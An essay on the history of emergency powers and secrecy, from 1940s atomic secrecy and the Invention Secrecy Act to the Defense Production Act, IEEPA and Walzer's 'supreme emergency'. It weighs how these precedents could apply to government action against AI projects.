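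The second attempt, which physicists made in 1940 without orders from any official, went better. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also used it as leverage, with Albert Einstein telling the government that it would be published if officials took no interest in the work. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he complied after his superior at Columbia also asked. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded the journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee was deciding what American physicists could publish on the subject.

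The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy did some good. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though the German project was also short of money, staff and official interest. But the secrecy also drew attention. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

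The scheme worked in 1940 partly because France was falling and physicists who had hated the idea a year earlier now felt they were at war. It also required little sacrifice, since they lost only some credit for a while and their colleagues could still read the papers.

### Restricted data

Congress made atomic secrecy compulsory in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided was safe to publish. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

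Under ordinary classification, a government document becomes secret when an official decides to restrict it, but restricted data is secret without any such decision. A physicist who works out a bomb design without ever having seen a government paper holds restricted data as soon as she has the idea. She commits a crime if she shows it to a friend while having reason to believe that it will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign country. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and some proposals to classify AI research would copy this arrangement.

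The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment it was created, because a private person's catastrophic discovery might otherwise be published before an official noticed it. This reversed the usual burden, since everything in the field was forbidden until the government permitted it. The early results were also poor. Klaus Fuchs, a physist on the wartime project, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before the Act existed, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The Act also cut off Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, but it kept the rule that such information was secret by default.

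### The Invention Secrecy Act

Congress used the same approach for patents in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, so publishing a patent for a weapon would show others how to build it. During both world wars, the government had ordered some applicants to keep their inventions secret. Congress acted in 1951 because the wartime orders were due to lapse when peace with Japan took effect, and the inventions would then have become public (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). The wartime power had something like a sunset clause, and Congress removed it just before it took effect.

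The Patent Office screens every application and sends suspicious ones to a defence agency. If the agency finds that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then gets no patent and may not disclose the invention. Breaking the order can be punished with a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. An order lasts a year, but the office renews it for as long as the agency asks. Orders in force during a declared national emergency continue until six months after the emergency ends, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

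The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

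In the video *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a more recent total of 6,543 orders in force, with 18 on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

Most of these orders probably do little harm. They usually concern work the government did or paid for, and about 40 percent of the new ones in 2024 were the mildest type, which mainly controls exports. For a private inventor, though, the review is weak. She may petition to have the order lifted, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency for decision, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office expects about five such petitions a year. She can also claim compensation, but she has to prove her losses on a product she was not allowed to show to customers. She also can't easily tell in advance what will attract an order, because the agencies' list of sensitive subjects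 is secret. A 1971 version that the government released included solar generators and inflatable boats.

Over the five years in the table, the office imposed 674 orders and lifted 81. Some of the old secrets may well deserve to be kept for decades. But annual renewal gives little protection, because the agency that wants an order can renew it without persuading anyone else and loses almost nothing by doing so.

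### Calls for war on the Soviet Union

While the United States alone had the bomb, some people believed the danger justified using preventive force against the Soviet Union before it could build its own. Most lawyers now think such force is unlawful.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led marches for nuclear disarmament, argued after Hiroshima that the West should threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In a letter of May 1948 he wrote that a war would be worthwhile even if the Red Army first overran western Europe and set its civilisation back by centuries. That November, in a talk at Westminster School, he said that if Soviet policy did not change there were three possibilities: war before the Russians had atomic bombs, a far more destructive war after they had them, or submission. Newspapers reported that he wanted the first. He complained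 that they had misrepresented him, and for some years he denied ever having supported preventive war, but he admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. He explained that he had expected the Russians to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and advised the American military, thought war with the Soviet Union was certain and had no hope that a threat would be enough. In its 1957 obituary, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

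Von Neumann's conclusion follows from his premise that a later war was certain. The arithmetic is the same as in the Iraq example, with the later war in place of the feared attack. If the later war was certain, an early war was better as long as the later one would be even slightly worse, and every month of Soviet bomb-building made it worse. If the probability was one in ten, the later war had to be more than ten times as deadly to justify the early one. The case for an early war therefore depended on the probability of a later one, which game theory could not supply.

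By 1950 some officials were advocating preventive war in public. On August 25, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews told a crowd in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", which would make Americans the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, and Truman later sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador. A week after the speech, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran its Air War College. He had told a reporter that, given the order, he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites in a week, and that when he met Christ, "I think I could explain to Him that I had saved civilization." Truman rejected preventive war in a radio address on the day of the suspension.

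His advisers had already considered the idea in secret. The Soviet test of August 1949 had ended the American monopoly far sooner than Washington expected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. In April 1950 a group under the State Department official Paul Nitze completed the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which compared four policies: carrying on as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of Western strength. *NSC 68* predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, and named 1954 as the year disaster might come.

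The drafters also took the argument for war seriously. Its supporters said the Soviet Union was already at war with the West, so an attack would not really start a war (the State Department made a similar argument about Iran in April 2026). Some added that democracies would never mobilise properly without a war. The drafters called this second argument powerful, but rejected war for three main reasons.

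The first reason was military. American bombs could do terrible damage, but the drafters did not think bombing alone would make Moscow surrender. Soviet armies could still occupy most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the countries it was supposed to protect. The second reason was moral. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and doubt that their government had honestly tried for peace, and even more people abroad would feel the same. The third reason followed from the second. Even after a military victory, the United States would struggle to build a stable peace if much of the world regarded it as an aggressor.

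NSC 68 allowed one exception to its rejection of preventive war, for an attack that was demonstrably a counter-attack against "a blow which is on its way or about to be delivered". This is close to the standard for anticipatory self-defence. The report kept to it despite projecting that the Soviet Union would be capable of a surprise attack by 1954, and recommended a military build-up instead of preventive war.

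### What one case of survival can prove

Russell's forecast was wrong, and so was the one von Neumann had been certain of. The Soviet Union tested a bomb nine months after Russell's talk and a thermonuclear device in 1953. Its policy changed little for years, yet the West neither fought the war Russell predicted nor submitted. He had left out a fourth possibility, that two hostile states with nuclear weapons would deter each other for decades.

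Suppose the chance of nuclear war between the two sides had been the same every year from 1950 to 2026. At 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for all 76 years would be about 1 in 3,000, and at 5 percent about 1 in 50. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against the view that it was close to certain. But at 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war would be 47 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be 93 percent, so the record hardly helps distinguish those two risks, although one is ten times the other.

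The real risk also varied a great deal. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the officers of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges argued, by some accounts, about whether to fire a nuclear torpedo. Every fact in the record is consistent with the view that the world was lucky. Survivors also have some reason to doubt that their history was as safe as it looks, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it as evidence.

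We can learn more from the record about necessity. Advocates of preventive war were right that the window for it was closing, but wrong that nothing milder would do. The United States chose a build-up instead, and no Soviet attack came after the window closed. The build-up may not have been the reason, since the Soviet leadership may never have intended to attack. In that case, the build-up was partly wasted, and a preventive war would have killed millions to stop an attack that was never coming. Either way, the advocates' plan would have made certain a war that was otherwise only possible.

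### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, known as the Pentagon Papers. The Nixon administration asked the courts for a prior restraint. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justification.

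Later courts and officials have used Justice Potter Stewart's opinion as a test. He believed the government was right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted against the government because he could not say that publishing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

Stewart's test is strict because the harm must meet all four conditions. "Surely" excludes harm that is merely possible, so a small chance of something terrible would fail the test. "Direct" excludes harm that depends on what many other people choose to do later, and "immediate" is an imminence requirement much like Webster's. "Irreparable" covers the second step of the argument for emergency powers, that nobody could undo the catastrophe, but Stewart did not treat irreparability as enough without the other three.

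Other opinions at the U.S. Supreme Court left some room for the government. Justice William Brennan rejected restraints based on "surmise or conjecture", but allowed that suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust might be justified even in peacetime. Justice Byron White stressed that Congress had not authorised an injunction of this kind. In 1979 the government brought a case that involved both nuclear weapons and a statute authorising an injunction.

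### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland and asked it to check the facts. Morland had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

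On March 26 Judge Robert Warren stopped publication, in what he believed was the first injunction of its kind in American history. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, acknowledged that the article alone would not enable someone to build a hydrogen bomb, which takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. But he found that it could help "a medium size nation to move faster", partly by sparing it the dead ends that had delayed others.

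He then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that people can repeal a bad law, overthrow a dictator or correct a judge. Wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also thought the injunction would do the public very little harm, because it covered only technical passages that nobody needed for a debate about nuclear policy. Before issuing it, he offered both sides mediation, which the magazine turned down.

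Warren said that the government had met Stewart's test, but it is hard to see how. The harm was neither direct nor immediate, because it required a government without the bomb to learn something from the article that it could not learn elsewhere, build the necessary industry, finish sooner than it otherwise would have, and then use the weapon in a war that would not have happened without it. Warren relied mainly on the size of the possible harm.

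He could be defended on the grounds that Stewart's test is too strict for harm on this scale, but that defense assumes the injunction would remove the risk. Suppose each of those four steps had a 1 in 10 chance, and that the resulting war would kill everyone. The total risk would be 1 in 10,000, and with more than four billion people alive in 1979, the expected loss would be over 400,000 lives. Preventing that loss would justify keeping a few paragraphs out of a magazine, but the government had much weaker evidence that the injunction would prevent it than that a thermonuclear war would be horrific.

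In the following weeks the magazine's side discovered that two classified reports on thermonuclear weapons had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three of the concepts it was trying to protect. In June the magazine asked the judge to lift the injunction. Warren refused, holding that a clerical mistake did not put the reports in the public domain and that it was "a matter of conjecture" whether any foreign agent had read them. This uncertainty helped to keep the injunction in force, although in 1971 Brennan had treated conjecture as a reason to refuse the government one.

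Other people were also working out the secret. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, counts more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had already revealed at least part of it. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described what he had learned in a letter to a senator, and copies went to newspapers. The government obtained a restraining order against Berkeley's student paper, but on September 16 the Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter in full. The next day the Justice Department dropped both cases, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

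The injunction lasted almost six months. It drew far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have, and it encouraged hobbyists to prove that the information was not secret. No public evidence shows that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, although a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so. The restricted data rules remain in force, but no higher court has endorsed or rejected Warren's "disparity of risk" because the case ended before an appeals court could rule.

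## Emergency statutes and how governments have used them, 1950 to 2026

The atomic secrecy laws dealt with one technology, but most U.S. emergency powers come from statutes that could apply to almost any danger. Apart from export law, a president who wanted to act against an AI project could choose from three main statutes.

| | What triggers it | What the president may then do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
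| Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that something is needed for national defence | Put government orders ahead of other customers', finance production, demand information | A sunset clause, which takes effect on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews the Act |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | A proclamation of emergency | Use emergency powers found in more than 130 other laws | After a year unless the president renews it, or earlier if the president or Congress ends it |
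| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad | Block or ban dealings in which foreigners have an interest | When the declared emergency ends |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act less than three months into the Korean War. The Act originally let the president requisition property and control wages, prices and consumer credit. Congress later let those powers expire, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts, and three parts of the Act remain.

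Under Title I, an official can give a government contract a priority rating. The supplier must then accept the order and fill it before other customers' orders, and can go to prison for wilfully refusing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get it without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies for industries the president considers essential. Title VII lets the government demand information from companies, a power the Biden administration used in 2023 to make AI developers report on their work.

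The president can use these powers under the Defense Production Act without declaring an emergency, and "national defence" has come to cover a great deal. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* traces the expansion to the energy shocks of the 1970s. Later presidents used the Act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals, and in 2026 officials threatened to use it against Anthropic. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Senator Phil Gramm once described the Act as "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" (quoted in Schadlow, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*), and Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

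The Act has always had a sunset clause. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, and has let it lapse at least twice since 1990, once for ten months and once for a few weeks in late 2025. The latest renewal, a single sentence in a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

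Congress seldom uses these renewals to reconsider the power itself, but in April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. By August, no senator had introduced a matching bill. The limit would also be weaker than it looks, because a president can declare a national emergency alone.

### The steel mills

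In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would endanger troops at the front.

Truman had milder options. The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law, would have let him seek an 80-day injunction against the strike. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to requisition property if it followed certain procedures. The government's lawyers told the courts that those procedures were "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The claim that existing procedures are too slow for a crisis is also the fourth step of the argument for emergency powers over AI.

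In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had it from neither. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories when it wrote the Taft-Hartley Act.

Later judges have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three groups. A president who acts with Congress's authority is in the strongest position. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, whether the act is lawful depends on the circumstances. When a president defies Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson thought that Truman's action belonged in this last group. He also doubted that the country's founders had forgotten to give the president general emergency powers. *One Emergency After Another*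 (Diamond, 2026) quotes his view that they suspected such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

The union struck for 53 days after the ruling. The strike cut arms production, but the front in Korea held. Officials were right that the stoppage would do harm, but they apparently overstated how much.

*Youngstown* would make it hard for a president to seize an AI laboratory by citing the danger alone. It is much less of an obstacle to a president who can cite a statute, and Congress has passed many of them.

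### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973 a Senate committee discovered that the United States had been under a declared emergency since Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933. Four separate declarations were still in force, including one for a 1970 postal strike, and about 470 legal provisions gave the president extra powers during an emergency. Congress ended the old declarations and set up a procedure for new ones. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes how it works:

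1. The president sends Congress a proclamation of emergency and publishes it.
2. The president names the statutes that officials will use. Without this step the proclamation has no legal effect.
3. The emergency lapses after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.
4. Congress can vote to end it at any time.

The National Emergencies Act grants no powers of its own. The powers come from other laws, which vary widely. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions one law that waives rules on dumping garbage at sea. The Act also doesn't define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one.

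Congress meant the fourth step to be the main check. Under the original Act, a majority of each house could end an emergency without the president's signature, a power called a legislative veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require the same process for ending an emergency.

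As a result, a president who wants an emergency to continue can veto the resolution that would end it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him. In the Senate, 34 members are enough to sustain the veto. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. Both houses voted to end it, by 245–182 and 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the votes needed to override him.

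According to Liberty Nation's *State of Emergency*, a partisan article that relies on a congressional report, Congress had acted on thirteen resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. That resolution ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, when President Biden was already planning to end it.

*Chadha* was probably sound constitutional law, but it undid the compromise behind the Act. Congress had agreed to let presidents declare emergencies easily because it could end them easily. After 1983, presidents could still declare emergencies as easily as before, but Congress had lost most of its power to end them.

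### IEEPA and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the statute presidents use most often after declaring an emergency. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from outside the country. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The United States uses these powers to freeze bank accounts and impose most of its sanctions. Congress exempted "information or informational materials", which is partly why two federal judges stopped the Trump administration from using IEEPA to ban TikTok in 2020.

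In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner. For a time the rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on February 20, 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government's case depended on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that they "cannot bear such weight". Congress listed many specific powers in IEEPA but did not mention tariffs, which it names plainly in other laws.

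The six justices in the majority disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine, an issue that matters more for other emergencies. Under the doctrine, a president who claims a power of great economic or political importance must point to clear authority from Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied it and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join that part because they thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. So no majority endorsed the view that judges should read emergency laws with special suspicion.

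The Court also left open whether a decades-long trade deficit was an emergency. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) points out that a president might still use IEEPA to impose quotas or a complete embargo. By the same reasoning, a president who banned American companies from selling AI services to certain foreigners would have a stronger legal case than one who taxed the sales, because the statute contains the word "prohibit" but not "tax". The statute's exemption for information might still be an obstacle to such a ban.

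The Court's ruling also came late, after the government had collected the tariffs for about a year, and it gave no guidance on refunds. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* puts the refunds at more than $200 billion, though other estimates are lower. The government can at least pay that money back. If a president used emergency powers to close a laboratory or publish a company's secrets, a ruling a year later would undo much less of the harm.

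### How long American emergencies last

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists at least 89 declarations between November 1979 and July 2025. More than 40 were still in force in June 2026, and 24 of those were over ten years old. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) notes.

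Declarations have also become more frequent. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists nine for roughly the first six months of Trump's second term. One was the trade-deficit emergency, which Trump renewed on March 24, 2026, a month after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was supposed to support.

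These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Of the 24 oldest emergencies, 22 involve IEEPA, and most of those support sanctions on particular governments or groups. A president who wants to keep sanctioning warlords in Somalia has to keep renewing the Somalia emergency, because Congress allowed these sanctions only during a declared emergency. Emergencies over sudden disasters have been much shorter. President Bush ended the one for Hurricane Katrina after two months, and nobody renewed the one for the 2009 flu pandemic.

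AI seems closer to the sanctions cases, because there would be no obvious time to end an emergency over a danger that might appear at any point in the next twenty years, whereas everyone can see when a hurricane has passed. A president would take a political risk by announcing that the danger was over, so on this record an AI emergency would probably last until a president lost interest in it.

### Evidence from other countries

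Bjørnskov and Voigt have done the best-known statistical work on emergency powers around the world. They asked a set of questions about each constitution's emergency clauses and combined the answers into an index of how much the constitution favours the executive. A country scores higher if, for example, its president can declare an emergency alone.

In *More Power to Government = More People Killed?* (2018), Bjørnskov and Voigt combined their index of constitutional emergency powers with records of natural disasters in many countries. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, to compare death tolls after disasters of similar severity. The more advantages a constitution gave the executive, the more people died, although the researchers had expected emergency powers to save lives. Basic rights also suffered more in countries where declaring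 an emergency was easier. Bjørnskov and Voigt thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

Their later paper *This Time Is Different?* examined the Covid-19 pandemic, when more governments declared emergencies at once than ever before. Ordinary political incentives did much to explain which governments declared one, and many governments used the pandemic as a pretext for restricting the press. Some governments avoided a formal declaration and ruled by decree instead, so rules that apply only to declared emergencies may miss some of the worst conduct.

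The link between emergency powers and deaths may not be causal, because countries did not receive their constitutions at random. A state with weak courts and poor roads may both give its president sweeping powers and lose more people in an earthquake, without the powers causing the deaths. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The findings about rights and the press are easier to believe because the governments' conduct is visible and their motive is obvious.

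These data cannot show how often emergency powers prevented a disaster. If governments declared 1,000 emergencies, and 999 achieved nothing but one prevented a war that would have killed ten million people, the declarations would have saved an average of 10,000 lives each. But a researcher would see only 1,000 declarations, the harm they did and no war, which is also what she would see if all 1,000 had been useless.

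Defenders of emergency powers can fairly use this point to rebut the claim that the statistics prove such powers worthless, but it is not evidence that the powers work. The data are more informative about how officials behave once they have emergency powers, and those findings are discouraging.

### Four theories of control

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed making a state of emergency harder to renew each time. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written with terrorist attacks in mind, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

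Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could have ended the Iran emergency in 1980. The bills before Congress have been milder. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Committees in both houses approved the bill in 2024 with only one vote against, but nobody had reintroduced it by May 2026, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

The escalating votes suit a terrorist attack, after which fear should fade, better than a lasting danger, since a fifth of the legislature could cancel a measure that was still needed. Ackerman's scheme would at least press the government to pass an ordinary law in the meantime, which seems right for AI.

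In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross feared that if the law makes room for emergencies, the exceptions will gradually become normal. He proposed keeping the law strict and accepting that officials may sometimes break it to avert a disaster. They would then have to admit what they had done, and the public would decide whether to punish them. A legislature could pardon them, a jury could acquit them, or voters could vote them out of office. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he raised troops and spent money without authority while Congress was away, then asked it to approve.

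An official who risks prison will probably think harder than one who only has to sign a proclamation. But Gross's model depends on the public finding out what the official did, and an official who secretly sabotaged a foreign AI project would have strong reasons never to admit it. If the official did confess, the public would have to judge whether the project would have caused a catastrophe that never happened. Public approval afterwards also wouldn't help anyone the official had killed.

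Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would leave most of the decision to the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that governments always trade some liberty for some security, and that the right balance changes when a threat grows. They say judges and legislators know less than the executive and act more slowly, and that both weaknesses matter more in an emergency. They accept that presidents make mistakes, but deny that anyone has shown presidents make more of them in emergencies than at other times, or that judges would correct more errors than they introduced.

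The argument for deferring to the executive is a fair challenge to critics of emergency powers, and many of them don't answer it. But it depends on the executive knowing more, which varies by subject. A president has spies and satellites to watch an enemy army, but the company that built a new AI model may know more than the president about what it can do. The 1952 steel case also counts against deference, since judges overruled the executive's forecast in wartime and the feared disaster did not follow.

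Luke Kemp, who has studied existential risk at Cambridge, believes that governments tend to overreact to crises by seizing control, which he called the "stomp reflex" in a 2021 essay for BBC Future. Research on disasters gives him some support. It finds that ordinary people rarely panic, while officials who expect panic often clamp down. The Covid findings about the press are also consistent with his view. However, many governments were slow to act in the first weeks of 2020, so a general claim of overreaction is too simple. A government can respond too late and still take powers it doesn't need. Kemp's claim is most convincing as a warning about which measures governments choose, and it gives little guidance on how early they should act.

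### Consensus instead of necessity

These theories mostly treat an emergency as an interruption, after which life should return to normal. In "Emergency Powers for Good", an article in the *William & Mary Law Review*, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos consider emergency measures meant to make permanent changes. The European Union, for example, used emergency powers to roughly double its budget. Such measures can't pass a proportionality test because they go well beyond restoring what existed before the crisis.

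Chachko and Linos propose that courts apply a different test to emergency measures. It requires a severe crisis, a clear procedure with time limits, and broad support across parties and institutions. The measure also must not fall more heavily on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. They apply the test to three American cases. Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt fail. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because the leaders of both parties and the president-elect supported it.

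Schmidt and Kimbrell reply in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that the car rescue shows how loose the test is. Congress had set up the rescue fund for financial institutions, and the Senate had voted down a separate bill to help the carmakers. They also argue that a crisis produces agreement by frightening people and silencing opponents, and that a permanent change does not really have a time limit. If there is a real consensus, they add, the Constitution already lets Congress express it by passing a law.

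Chachko and Linos respond in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security* that their test is stricter than the critics admit. They stress that a measure must satisfy every condition, and that the rule about vulnerable groups guards against agreement driven by fear.

Schmidt and Kimbrell make the stronger argument about the carmakers. Chachko and Linos's test is not very demanding, since it counts party leaders' support and discounts a failed Senate vote. Its rule about vulnerable groups guards against one kind of panic, in which a frightened majority turns on a minority, as when the United States interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. The rule would do little about a fear that everyone shares equally, such as the fear of extinction. If both parties became convinced that AI was about to kill everyone, they could agree on a drastic measure that burdened no particular group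 and still did nothing to reduce the danger. A court applying the test would have no reason to stop them, because the test requires consensus instead of necessity.

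## The philosophical case for exceptional measures against extinction, 1977 to 2022

### Supreme emergency

Constitutional lawyers mostly argue about who may use an emergency power and for how long. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer asked what an emergency can justify. He argued that a "supreme emergency", Winston Churchill's phrase, can justify deliberately killing civilians, which the rules of war forbid outright.

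*Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) details Walzer's two conditions for a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent, meaning that it is already present, not just feared in the future, and leaves no other way to fight. It must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as massacre on a large scale. Ordinary defeat doesn't qualify, since most wars are about relative gains and a country can survive losing one.

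Walzer's example was the British bombing of German cities. He thought that if Britain stood alone against the Nazis in late 1940 and could hit back only with bombers, it was justified in bombing cities until 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. Most of the bombs fell after that, when he considered the bombing a crime. He also thought that leaders who use the exception remain guilty of something, and he approved of the British government's refusal to honour Arthur Harris, who ran the bombing. He had earlier called this the problem of "dirty hands", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces to a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

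Bellamy rejects the exception as inconsistent, because Walzer bases his theory on rights that nobody may override and then lets a calculation of consequences override them. Bellamy also thinks that a rule with an exception for desperate cases protects civilians badly, because every country at war believes its case is desperate. He disputes the history too, since Canada, Australia and India were helping Britain in 1940 and Walzer himself admitted that Britain had other ways to fight. Bellamy thinks a desperate country always has other ways. It can attack military targets more aggressively, accepting that more civilians will die as a side effect, without aiming at civilians.

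The record of the bombing supports him on necessity. The Butt Report, an official British study from August 1941, found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. Bombing this inaccurate is hard to defend as the last hope of civilisation.

Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer's doctrine as "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of his thought. The philosopher Brian Orend accepts that supreme emergencies happen but describes them as moral tragedies, in which every available choice is a serious wrong. Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, sees no need for a special doctrine, because ordinary ethics already has rules for when a great harm justifies violating rights. *The supreme emergency of war*, a 2014 critique, argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes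 them, only such an emergency should justify waging war at all.

In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron asks whether the enemy could use the exception too. The question matters for AI because if fear of extinction justifies an American attack on a Chinese laboratory, it also justifies a Chinese attack on an American one. Each government could sincerely believe that the other's project was the reckless one.

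Human extinction easily meets Walzer's condition about the kind of danger, but his condition about closeness is an obstacle because the AI argument is almost entirely about a future danger. Walzer was less strict about striking first in a war between armies, where he required a "sufficient threat" rather than an imminent attack. Such a threat involves a manifest intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. A laboratory racing towards superintelligence might meet the last two requirements, but it would normally fail the first because its staff do not intend to injure anyone.

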